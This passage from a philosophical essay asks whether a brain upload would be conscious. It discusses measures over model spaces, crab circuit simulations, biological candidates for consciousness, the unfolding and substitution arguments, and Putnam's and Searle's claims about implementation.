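The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring the same answer for every equivalent description of a problem. The logarithmic weighting does well on this test because it gives 50 per cent whether one describes the time step by its length, its square or its inverse. That is some reason to prefer it for quantities without a natural scale, but it cannot cover a setting that might be zero, such as the strength of a connection, because zero has no logarithm.

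Another approach treats the conflicting answers as answers to different questions. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that Marinoff's attempt to resolve the paradox this way fails. But someone who claims that most models would not be conscious does not have to resolve the paradox. They can name a measure and explain why the share of models it gives matters.

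### Twenty choices with three options each

Even when each choice comes from a short list, so that the possible models can be counted, their number doesn't determine what share of them are conscious. Suppose a modeller makes twenty independent choices, each with three options, giving 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible models. If only one option works for each choice, then only one model is conscious, a share of about 3 in 10 billion. If two options work for each choice, about a million models are conscious, or about 3 in 10,000. If none of the choices matters and the models are otherwise adequate, all of them are conscious.

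These figures give the three options equal weight, so they depend on how the list divides the hardware. If the options are a conventional processor, a graphics processor and neuromorphic hardware, and only neuromorphic hardware would do, the share is one-third. If the list names four neuromorphic designs separately, four of the six options would do, and the share is two-thirds.

Physicists also have to decide what to count as one possibility. If two distinguishable particles can each be in either of two states, there are four equally likely arrangements. The particles share a state in two of them, so the probability of sharing is 1/2. For photons, only three arrangements count, also equally likely, so the probability is 2/3. Electrons never share a state. Physicists know which count applies to which particles because they can compare the predictions with experiments. No comparable experiment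 could reveal the right weights for models of a brain, because no natural process selects such models at random.

Still, if many choices matter, the result does not depend much on the measure. Suppose again that only one option works for each of the twenty choices. That option would need almost 97 per cent of the weight in each choice for the conscious model to have half the total weight. Someone who could show that twenty independent choices each have a single right answer could therefore say that most models fail, under almost any measure that did not already favour the right answers.

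But choices are often not independent. Suppose the twenty choices form ten pairs, and a model works if and only if the two choices in each pair have the same option. Then 1 in 59,049 models works, yet every option for every choice appears in exactly a third of the successful models. Someone who examined the choices one at a time would find no wrong options, although nearly all the combinations fail.

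### Twenty million versions of a small circuit

Real nerve cells can compensate for one another in a similar way. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured the share of successful models for a small circuit in the nervous system of crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which the pacemaker cells fire a burst, then a cell called LP, then several cells called PY. In lobsters, the cycle takes about 1.5 seconds.

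The researchers reduced the circuit to three model neurons with seven connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 trios. Four of the connections could each have five strengths and the other three could each have six, which makes 5⁴ × 6³, or 135,000, sets of strengths. The researchers simulated every combination of trio and strengths, or 20,250,000 circuits.

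In 4,047,375 of them, or 20 per cent, the cells fired in the right order. The researchers then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the lengths of the bursts and the gaps between them, to fall within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of all those simulated. Finally, they chose three successful circuits and looked for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found between 207 and 633 for each, or about 1 to 3 in every 100,000 circuits simulated. The share of circuits that counted as a match therefore depended on how close a match the researchers required.

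The successful 2.2 per cent of circuits still varied widely. They included all 150 trios of neurons, and six of the seven connections ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of successful circuits. A later study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found similar variety with a different kind of model. In a set of circuits with closely matched rhythms, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of their permitted range.

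A share of 2.2 per cent can thus amount to nearly half a million working models. Even with so small a share, a modeller need not set each parameter precisely, since a change in one can make up for a change in another. This fits findings in animals, where the density of a given type of ion channel in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between individuals. If conscious human brains vary as much, they already occupy a wide region of the model space.

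The 2.2 per cent also depends on which connection strengths the researchers chose to test. For connections to PY, they tested 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 nanosiemens, a logarithmic scale with zero added. If they had used 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for the connection from LP to PY, only one of the six values, instead of three, would have been 3 or less. If circuits with strengths of 0, 1 and 3 succeed about equally often, this change alone would reduce the share to about 0.7 per cent.

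Prinz and colleagues had also selected the neurons. They started from a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons and kept only those that behaved like the real cells in isolation. Nine qualified as pacemakers, 31 as LP cells and 57 as PY cells, and they took their five or six versions of each from these. Only about 3 in a million billion of the possible trios from the database consist of cells that qualified. Other trios might have produced the rhythm too, but nobody tested them, so the share of trios of unselected neurons that would produce it is unknown.

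Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, criticise the conclusion that real circuits vary as freely as the simulated ones, and question whether databases of models are suitable for settling the matter. The simulation study counted circuits with the right rhythm, and nobody supposes that three model neurons are conscious, so it does not estimate the share of brain models that would be conscious. It does show how to measure the share of models with a visible property, and how much that share depends on the measure and the standard of success.

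### Nobody picks a model at random

The main objection to the argument is that these shares describe a random draw, and nobody would make an upload by drawing a model at random. Engineers regularly produce things that a random draw almost never would. A line of 100 keyboard characters can take about 10¹⁹⁸ forms, almost none of which are working computer code, yet programmers write working code every day. Prinz and colleagues found nine suitable pacemakers among 1.7 million neurons because they knew what pattern of firing to look for. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes an algorithm that finds settings that fit the data for a 31-parameter model of the crab's circuit. Just ten possible values for each parameter would give 10³¹ combinations, but the algorithm doesn't have to try them all.

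This objection is correct, since the makers of an upload would be copying a scanned brain. But in all these examples, someone can see whether the result works. A programmer runs the code, and a neuroscientist looks at the rhythm. With the twenty three-way choices, how much testing helps depends on what the makers can see. If they can test each choice separately, 40 tests are enough, because when two options fail, the third must be right. If they learn only whether the complete model works, they might need 3.5 billion tests. If they get no signal, testing doesn't help, and unless they have some other guide, their chance of getting every choice right remains 3 in 10 billion.

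An upload's behaviour helps its makers with some choices but perhaps not with others. In models of the pyloric circuit, a modeller who selects circuits for the right rhythm will almost always end up with a weak connection from LP to PY. But the fast connection from the pacemaker to PY is equally likely to have any of the six strengths tested, so selecting for the rhythm doesn't help the modeller choose its strength. If experience depended on a property that behaviour constrained just as little, even perfect behaviour would not make the right choice more likely.

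The makers could also look beyond ordinary behaviour. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing circuits can reveal differences between ones that seem identical. For example, the way a pulse of current shifts the timing of a rhythm may show how strongly particular neurons are connected. Such experiments can help make an upload a more faithful copy of the brain's mechanisms, but they can't show that it is conscious unless we already know which mechanisms matter for consciousness. *Conscious Entities*, for instance, tentatively suggests that a simulation would have to preserve the causal relationships between events in the brain. Engineers could check for those relationships, but only someone who agreed with that suggestion would treat the result as a test for consciousness.

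Natural selection had no direct signal of experience either. It favoured animals for what their bodies and brains did, and it still produced conscious brains. That would have been very lucky if consciousness were extremely rare among systems that behave intelligently. It seems more likely that, at least in animals, the processes behind intelligent behaviour tend to produce consciousness too. A biological theorist can reply that evolution worked only with living cells. If consciousness requires living tissue, every brain that evolved met that requirement, and nothing an engineer builds in silicon does. The luck may also be less surprising than it looks, because only conscious creatures can wonder how they came to be conscious.

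It is therefore a mistake to treat the invisible choices as separate gambles. Suppose there are ten of them, and the makers have a one-in-three chance of getting each right. If all ten certainly matter, the chance of a conscious upload is 1 in 59,049. But suppose there is a 40 per cent probability that none of them matters, because consciousness depends only on features the makers have already checked. The chance is then just over 40 per cent, and a hundred more invisible choices would hardly change it. Evidence that some biological detail beyond the firing of neurons matters to experience, or that none does, would change it a great deal.

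## How much biological detail the right model needs

Evidence that some biological detail matters to experience would change the estimated chance that an upload is conscious more than any count of models could. Such evidence is hard to get because researchers learn about experience from what people and animals say and do. A detail that alters how neurons fire will probably alter behaviour at some point, and an experiment can detect that, but no experiment of this kind could detect a detail that altered only experience.

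In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask whether each feature that supposedly sets living brains apart is unique to biology and whether it matters for consciousness. They find that existing proposals have some support on one point or the other, but not on both. For someone building an upload, a feature that matters for consciousness but is not unique to biology is one more thing to include.

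### Candidates beyond spikes and wiring

Dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, are the candidate with the most direct evidence. In 2016 the neuroscientist Naoya Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to respond when something moved their whiskers. Calcium activity in the upper dendrites of certain cortical neurons was linked to how strong a touch had to be for the mice to detect it, and altering that activity shifted this threshold. The experiment bears on perception, but because the researchers could observe only the animals' responses, it doesn't separate feeling a touch from using the information to act.

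Dendrites also make a neuron harder to model. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical cell. The networks needed five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when one type of receptor was removed from the simulated cell. An integrate-and-fire unit is therefore a poor substitute for such a cell, but a larger program can reproduce its output. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that experiments have linked dendrites to consciousness, but point out that nobody has shown that a machine couldn't have the relevant features.

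LSD acts on receptors for serotonin, a neuromodulator. In 2017 Katrin Preller and colleagues gave volunteers LSD after either a placebo or ketanserin, a drug that blocks one type of serotonin receptor. Ketanserin prevented the changes in experience that the volunteers reported after taking LSD with a placebo. This is about as close as an experiment can come to tying a kind of molecule to experience. But the evidence consists of reports, and for the reports to change, some neurons must have fired differently. A model could reproduce that change in firing by adjusting how easily its neurons fire, without simulating serotonin molecules.

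Biologists long regarded glia as support cells for neurons. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put young zebrafish in a virtual environment that stopped responding when the fish swam. The fish struggled and then gave up for a while. With each failed attempt, calcium built up in glial cells called radial astrocytes, which led the fish to stop. Interfering with the astrocytes made the fish less likely to give up, and activating them made the fish stop swimming. A model without glia would get this behaviour wrong unless another part of it tracked the failures. We can't tell from the study whether the fish felt anything like frustration.

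Neurons can also influence their neighbours without synapses, through the weak electric fields around them. A wiring diagram leaves out this influence. Costas Anastassiou and colleagues tested the effect in slices of rat cortex in 2011. The fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt but could strongly affect when it fired, especially if the fields varied slowly. Because the tissue was in a dish, the result is not direct evidence about behaviour or experience.

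The last candidate is the molecular state inside a cell. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues (2014) trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating two of their inputs a fixed interval apart. The cells learned to pause at the right moment, although the stimulation that triggered the pause carried no information about timing. The researchers concluded that the cell itself stores the interval. If so, a model that stores memories only as synaptic strengths would lose the interval. That loss would affect behaviour, since animals use such pauses to time a blink, but it may matter little for experience, because people without a cerebellum report no loss of consciousness.

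Every one of these details affected which neurons fired, or when, since researchers would not have detected an effect otherwise. The results are a good reason to doubt that spikes and wiring alone can copy a brain's behaviour, but they cannot show whether an accurate description of firing, however detailed, would meet McLean's third condition and encode the experience.

### Continuous values, chaos and quantum effects

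Some critics think the problem is digital computing itself, not a part missing from the model. A computer rounds a neuron's continuously varying voltage to a limited number of digits, and because neurons can behave chaotically, the rounding errors grow.

Klatzmann and Doerig reply with the example of the weather. A forecast soon goes wrong in detail, but a climate model can still reproduce how large hurricanes are, how fast they move and how they form. Chaotic systems stay within a characteristic range of patterns, which a digital model can share. A critic would have to explain why consciousness depends on the exact path of the brain's activity when the formation of hurricanes does not depend on the exact path of the weather. This dependence would also be odd, since a slight change of temperature puts a living brain on a different path too.

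Chandaria and colleagues describe a stronger claim by the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann. In principle, a network whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many digits can compute functions that no digital computer can. The network would have to use those digits, but the constant noise in a brain would swamp all but the first few. Siegelmann's result is about idealised networks, and there is no evidence that neurons have this ability.

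Quantum effects would be a more serious obstacle. Describing *n* two-state particles whose states depend on one another can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could store. If a brain relied on such states on a large scale, simulating it on an ordinary computer might be impossible in practice, even if it were possible in principle. But the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these states would break down in the brain within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer, so most researchers treat the brain as a classical system.

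### What a fly's wiring predicts

Work on fruit flies shows how much a model can do without most of these details. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published in 2024, describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections from the fly's central brain. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, determines how strongly one unit affects another, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether that effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

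When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, then tested those predictions by switching on the neurons with light in living flies.

This is an impressive result for such a simple model. But the path from tasting sugar to extending the proboscis is short, and one would expect wiring to matter most in short paths. A hungry fly responds to weaker sugar than a fed one, partly because of dopamine, even though the wiring is much the same in both.

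Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt with missing details in another way. They built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, and used machine learning to find values for the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses that let the network detect motion. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although it had not been trained on any recordings of neurons. Networks with the right wiring but no training on the task predicted the activity poorly, and so did trained networks without the right wiring.

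A simple case shows why wiring isn't enough. Suppose each spike in neuron A raises the voltage of neuron B by 10 millivolts. If B's threshold is 8 millivolts above its resting voltage, B fires every time A does. If the threshold is 12 millivolts above, B fires only when two spikes arrive close together. The connectome would be the same in both cases.

A later paper, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, summarises theoretical results showing that one wiring diagram is often compatible with many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which pattern is correct. If this holds for real brains, the makers of an upload could fill in many missing values without recording every cell. They would still need recordings from the particular brain being uploaded, and a brain preserved after death could not provide them.

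As with the crab circuit, matching a network's output does not guarantee matching its mechanism. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared 3,400 artificial networks trained on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or keeping track of a position. Networks that performed similarly could work in very different ways. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths more varied.

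Even the complete fly connectome supports different accounts of how the brain works. Analyses that treat it as a graph find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds instead that the activity is best described in terms of small, independent groups of neurons, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. Deciding between these accounts will require experiments that stimulate neurons and measure the effects elsewhere in the brain. The answer matters under integrated information theory because a brain of nearly independent groups would have much less integrated information.

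### Virtual bodies, and the distance to mammals

Researchers have also connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body in a virtual environment. Schilling and Krauss (2026) write in *Can artificial systems become conscious?* that the virtual fly groomed itself and looked for food, and that some of its behaviour seemed spontaneous. They think that consciousness depends on a continuous loop between a cognitive system, a body and an environment, and that all three could be virtual. On this view, giving the simulated brain a body to regulate matters more than modelling its molecules.

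The simulated brain may not be responsible for all of a virtual fly's behaviour. A connectome of the brain alone does not include the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. A virtual body controlled by that brain therefore needs a substitute for the cord, and a well-designed substitute could produce lifelike grooming from a very crude command. Scrambling the brain model's wiring and checking whether the behaviour remains lifelike could help show how much the model contributes. Even a perfect result would not show whether the simulation is conscious, since nobody knows whether real flies are.

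In mammals, the data are far more limited. The best data set combining wiring and activity, from the MICrONS project, covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, and a whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes a version with both kinds of data for nearly 12,000 neurons. Artificial networks with initial connections based on these data did better on decision tasks than networks without such constraints. The data are therefore useful for building better networks, but improving performance on these tasks is far from reproducing what a particular mouse's brain would do.

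Another problem is that nobody knows all the levels of organisation in the brain or how they are connected, as Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*. They suggest modelling some regions in more detail than others, which makes sense for studying a particular function. For an upload, though, the modeller would have to know in advance which regions can safely be modelled crudely.

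In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) proposes avoiding much of this work by training a model only on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour. He conjectures that, with enough data, the model would reproduce the animal's conscious states without representing synapses or proteins. He estimates that recording from 128 areas in each of 15 rodents for two years would provide around 100 trillion data points, comparable to the amount of text used to train a large language model.

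His main evidence is that electrical stimulation of the brain can cause vivid images, emotions and even an urge to act. He infers that a conscious state depends on the pattern of activity and not on how the pattern came about. But surgeons only start the activity artificially, and the rest of the brain responds normally. The evidence therefore shows that a conscious state can occur without its usual cause, but not that it can occur without the causal connections within the brain. A hundred trillion data points from 128 areas also contain very little information about what single neurons inside those areas were doing.

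### The unfolding argument

If someone overcomes all these difficulties and builds two models that behave exactly alike, a theory of consciousness might still say that one is conscious and the other is not. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues that no experiment could support such a theory. The paper targets theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, including integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. Recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness requires feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones.

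A recurrent network contains loops, so a unit's activity can affect the same unit later. In a feedforward network, signals only move from one layer to the next. For example, a unit in a recurrent network might switch on when a light flashes and then keep itself on through a loop. For a trial lasting three time steps, a feedforward chain of three units can produce the same result. The first unit is on if the light is on at step one. The second is on if the first was on or the light is on at step two. The third is on if the second was on or the light is on at step three, so it ends in the same state as the looped unit. "Unfolding" converts a whole recurrent network in this way, though the result often needs many more neurons.

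The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness through reports, or through measurements that reliably go with reports.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Scientists cannot assume from the start that a certain kind of internal activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which kind does.
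5. Therefore a causal structure theory is false if feedforward networks can be conscious, and untestable if its defenders insist that they cannot.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the parts of a brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same spikes to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. They add that causal structure theories have the same problem with the content of experience. In principle, a system could report seeing a cat while integrated information theory implies that it is smelling ham.

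They also explain why brains might contain so many loops even if consciousness doesn't require them. Recurrent networks usually need fewer neurons, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. A measure of integration could then be a good sign of consciousness in humans even if consciousness isn't integration.

A later version of the unfolding argument, from Herzog, Schurger and Doerig's *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022), is closer to the case of an upload. As Usher, Negro and colleagues describe it in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), this version replaces the feedforward network with a computer simulation of the person's brain that controls a robot. The robot passes every test of consciousness that the person passes, so Herzog and colleagues argue that there would be no reason to call one conscious and the other not.

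### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the problem to almost every theory. Let *o* be all the data from an experiment. Part of it, such as a brain scan, concerns the system's internal workings, and part consists of reports or other behaviour. A theory uses the internal data to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(*o*). The experimenter uses the reports to infer an experience, inf(*o*). There is a mismatch if

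inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*),

which means that the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicted.

Suppose a woman looks at a tomato and says that she sees red. One theory holds that experience requires recurrent processing. Her brain has the right loops, so the theory predicts an experience of red, which matches her report. If her brain were replaced with a feedforward system that gave the same report, the experimenter would still infer an experience of red, but the theory would predict none, so either the theory is wrong or the report is misleading.

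Kleiner and Hoel call such a change a substitution. They prove that if the internal data can vary independently of the reports, and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, then substitutions exist for every possible report. In that case, either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. A theory avoids this if its predictions depend strictly on the reports, but then its predictions can never disagree with the inferences, so no experiment could falsify it. The crudest such theory is that anything that acts conscious is conscious.

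Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, extends the argument from physical systems to programs. Every function that a computer can calculate has a shortest program that calculates it. If a theory treats a program and its shortest equivalent differently, substituting the shortest program falsifies the theory. If the theory always treats them alike, only the inputs and outputs matter. A functionalist who thinks that the method of a computation matters therefore faces the same problem as a supporter of integrated information theory.

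Hoel's own solution is to connect consciousness with continual learning. A fixed feedforward network may match a person's behavior today, but it will not change with experience as the person does. This would rule out consciousness in an upload whose synapses never change, but probably not in one that learns. It is less clear that the solution works in principle. A table that lists a response for every possible history of inputs, up to the length of a lifetime, would match everything the person did as a result of learning, and most people would not want to call the table conscious.

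### What the arguments leave standing

In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) replies to Kleiner and Hoel that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. That protects a theory only if its predictions about consciousness depend on something that no substitution can change. If they depend entirely on inputs and outputs, the theory is no longer automatically falsified, but it can't be falsified at all.

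Usher and colleagues think the unfolding argument proves too much. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so the same reasoning would make theories about the algorithms behind human thought unscientific, yet psychologists do make progress in finding out which algorithms people use. Herzog and colleagues had answered an earlier objection of this type by saying that if a global workspace (a system that makes information available throughout the brain) is defined by its function, a lookup table for that workspace also has one. Usher and colleagues find this hard to accept, because searching a table and broadcasting information are different processes.

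They also reject the fourth premise. A report is good evidence of experience only if the speaker has no reason to lie, the path from experience to speech is intact, and the speaker resembles us in relevant ways. Scientists can use what they learn about human brains to judge the last condition. For example, they could temporarily disrupt recurrent processing in their own brains and see whether their experience changes. If recurrent processing turned out to be necessary for experience in humans, that would be some reason to doubt that a robot without it was conscious.

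This reply rebuts the claim that causal structure theories are unscientific, because evidence from humans can make such a theory more or less likely. It doesn't help much with uploads. Disrupting the loops in a person's brain also disrupts whatever the loops do, so the experiment cannot show whether consciousness depends on the loops themselves or on the function they perform. An upload would function like the original brain but have a different physical structure. We would need to know which kind of similarity matters before we could decide whether the upload was similar enough for its reports to count as evidence of consciousness.

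Herzog and colleagues also object that if experience can vary without affecting what people say, as integrated information theory allows, nobody can trust reports of experience. Yet the theory starts from claims about what experience is like, which people know about and discuss through such reports. A defender could answer that reports and experiences happen to match in humans. This is possible, but the defender needs a reason to believe it other than the reports themselves.

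Klatzmann and Doerig apply similar reasoning to biology. Experiments can test the claim that living tissue matters because it processes information in ways that machines cannot, but not the claim that it matters only because of what it is made of. They admit that the second claim could still be true, so experiments may not settle the question for someone deciding whether to be uploaded. Critics of simulated consciousness also bear some of the burden of proof. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that calling a system a simulation doesn't establish that it lacks consciousness, and that a critic has to say which structure is missing.

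In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) give an example where recording everything inside the brain would not solve the problem. They simulated a tiny visual system with two inputs and five cortical neurons. Green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded each neuron's voltage during green light, then connected a device that corrected any difference between the neuron's voltage and the recording.

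When they showed the green light again, there was nothing to correct, so the device injected no current and the neurons behaved exactly as before. But if the light had been red, the device would have forced all five neurons to fire. The network could no longer respond differently to different colours, so on a common view of computation it was no longer doing the same computation. If experience depends on computation, a device can therefore change or remove experience without injecting any current. Gidon and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for computational functionalism. A functionalist can accept the result, just as supporters of integrated information theory accept that experience can change when a drug prevents an already silent neuron from firing. No recording made during the green light would reveal the difference, so one would have to change the light to detect it.

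### Replacing part of one's own brain

A person might be able to tell from their own experience whether a machine is conscious. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed connecting one hemisphere of a person's brain to a machine that replaces the other. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half of the visual field, so if the person still saw both halves as a single scene, the machine would apparently be contributing experience of its own.

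However, the living hemisphere would receive its usual signals from the machine, so this test has the same problem as Chalmers's switch. The person would think and say "I can see everything" whether or not half the scene had vanished from their experience. Replacing only one region, such as the visual cortex, would not avoid the problem.

Existing implants provide only limited evidence about whether experience depends on biological detail, because they send signals to living tissue, and a biological theorist can say that this tissue produces the experience. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual cortex through implanted electrodes. Schilling and Krauss note that people use artificial sensory implants without any sign that their experience is disrupted. A stronger test would replace tissue that is itself responsible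 for experience, but researchers disagree about which tissue that is.

A failed replacement could still be informative. Suppose the patient said the left side of the room had gone dark. The artificial part must then have sent different signals from the original, and the engineers would know that their model lacked something. They could add dendritic computation, neuromodulators or glia until the complaint disappeared. Such experiments could show how much detail a model needs to preserve everything a person can notice and report.

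A successful replacement would also be some evidence that the right information processing is enough for consciousness and that a chip can do it. Someone might give that view a probability of 40 per cent, with 30 per cent for a second view, that living tissue processes information in a way no chip can match, and 30 per cent for a third, that living tissue matters only because of what it is made of. If the replacement were certain to work on the first and third views but had only a 10 per cent chance of working on the second, a success would raise the probability of the first view from 40 per cent to about 55 per cent. Further successes could raise it to about 57 per cent at most, because they would not count against the view that only the material matters.

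## Whether a computer runs one definite model

If the right information processing is enough for consciousness, the makers of an upload need to know which processing their machine carries out. Having written the program may not settle this, because people can read the changing voltages in a running computer as more than one computation. Lerchner took this to mean that a computation exists only for someone who describes it. Others have claimed that even a rock or a wall runs every program. If they were right, choosing a model for an upload would be pointless, because any machine would already be running all of them.

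### One gate, two functions

A logic gate can be built to output a high voltage if both inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. An engineer can let high stand for 1 or for 0.

| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

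If high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high voltage counts as 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer concludes from swaps like this that running a particular computation is not an intrinsic property of a physical system. He compares it to being a table, which depends on human practices.

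Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, labels each of the three wires separately, which gives eight labellings and eight different functions. None of these functions is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR has a 1 in two rows of its truth table, but all eight functions have a 1 in either one row or three.

A change of labels shouldn't worry a functionalist like Chalmers. If someone swaps the labels 0 and 1 throughout a computer, every AND becomes an OR, but each part still depends on the others as before. His notion of functional organization covers only that pattern of dependence, so both labelings describe the same organization.

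A gate with three voltage levels is a harder case. Suppose its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If medium also counts as 1, it computes OR. These readings group the voltages differently, so neither is a renaming of the other. When one input is medium and the other is high, the output is medium, which is 0, 1 → 0 on the first reading and 1, 1 → 1 on the second.

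*Are algorithms always arbitrary?* (Percy, 2024) cites examples of such gates from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, who credits the original idea to Black. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to run different complex automata at once. (An automaton is a machine defined by its possible states and the rules for moving between them.) If running the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system might have two minds. Ordinary chips mostly avoid this problem because their gates settle at one of only two voltage levels.

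### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a much stronger claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, runs every finite automaton. The proof relies on a very simple account of implementation, in which a system runs a computation if someone can map its physical states to the computation's states so that they come in the right order.

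Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, which all differ slightly because light, air and heat keep disturbing the rock. If A means "r₁ or r₃" and B means "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for a sequence of any length, including the states of a simulated brain.

Searle similarly claimed that a wall has so many molecules, moving in so many ways, that some pattern in their movement should match the workings of WordStar, an early word processor.

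Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's argument fails because implementing a computation takes much more than matching the states of one run. He requires that the system would make the right transition from every state of the computation, including states it never enters. Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually passed through, so it doesn't specify what would have happened if the rock had started in B.

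On its own, this requirement is too easy to meet. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* summarises Chalmers's own counterexample, a clock that never repeats a reading next to a dial that nobody turns. Suppose an automaton switches between A and B at every step. With the dial at 1, the clock readings 0, 1 and 2 stand for A, B and A. With the dial at 2, they stand for B, A and B. The dial is at 1, but if it had been at 2, the right sequence would still have followed. Someone could draw up a similar list for any automaton, so by this requirement a clock and a dial with enough positions would run all of them.

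This mapping works because it treats the automaton's whole state as a single item, but a brain model's state has billions of components. Chalmers therefore also requires a separate physical part for each component, in its own region of space. For a computation with ten on–off components, ten parts of the rock would have to make the right transition from each of their 1,024 combined states. A model of 10¹¹ neurons would need at least 10¹¹ such parts. To run WordStar, the molecules in Searle's wall would have to affect one another as the program's bits would if the user pressed a different key, and there is no reason to think that any set of them does.

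Schweizer thinks causal requirements like these exclude genuine computations. Someone can work out 2 + 1 = 3 by drawing each stage of a Turing machine's tape with pencil and paper, and no drawing causes the next. One could answer that the person looks at each drawing before making another, so the causal chain runs through the person. He also imagines someone who flips a coin at each step and follows the rule only if it lands heads. If it always lands heads, he says, that person has carried out the algorithm. This is a fair point about what people call computing, but a functionalist about consciousness can reasonably require more of a machine than someone who only needs it to add correctly.

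Stoica objects that if a machine needed the same structure as the data it processes, there would be no universal computers. One universal Turing machine has two symbols and 18 internal states, yet it can simulate machines with far more of both. Chalmers's requirement doesn't have to be so strict, because a group of cells on the tape could serve as one part. Stoica answers that any pattern could then count as a part, which would make the requirement useless, so a defender needs a rule for which patterns count.

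### When the mapping does the work

Chalmers himself pointed out a loophole. If a system copies all the information about its earlier state into every part, a mapping can give each part whatever value the rules call for. Mallah shows that this works even for a weighing scale. Suppose the scale has eight spots for weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 grams, and any spot may be empty. The pointer shows a different total for each of the 256 combinations. If the pointer's position counts as 1 when the total is prime and as 0 otherwise, every combination gives the right answer, so the scale seems to test whether numbers are prime. If a missing weight counts as 1 in the 1-gram and 16-gram spots, even an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

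The scale only adds the weights, and whoever drew up the list of primes worked out which totals are prime. Mallah blocks such cases by requiring that a part's physical state reveal no more about the earlier values that determined it than the part's assigned value does, and that it not reveal the present values of other parts. A pointer at 17 shows exactly which weights are on the scale, but the value "prime" leaves many possibilities open, so the scale fails the first requirement. The AND gate passes because a high output shows only that both inputs were high, which the value 1 also shows, and a low output doesn't show which input was low.

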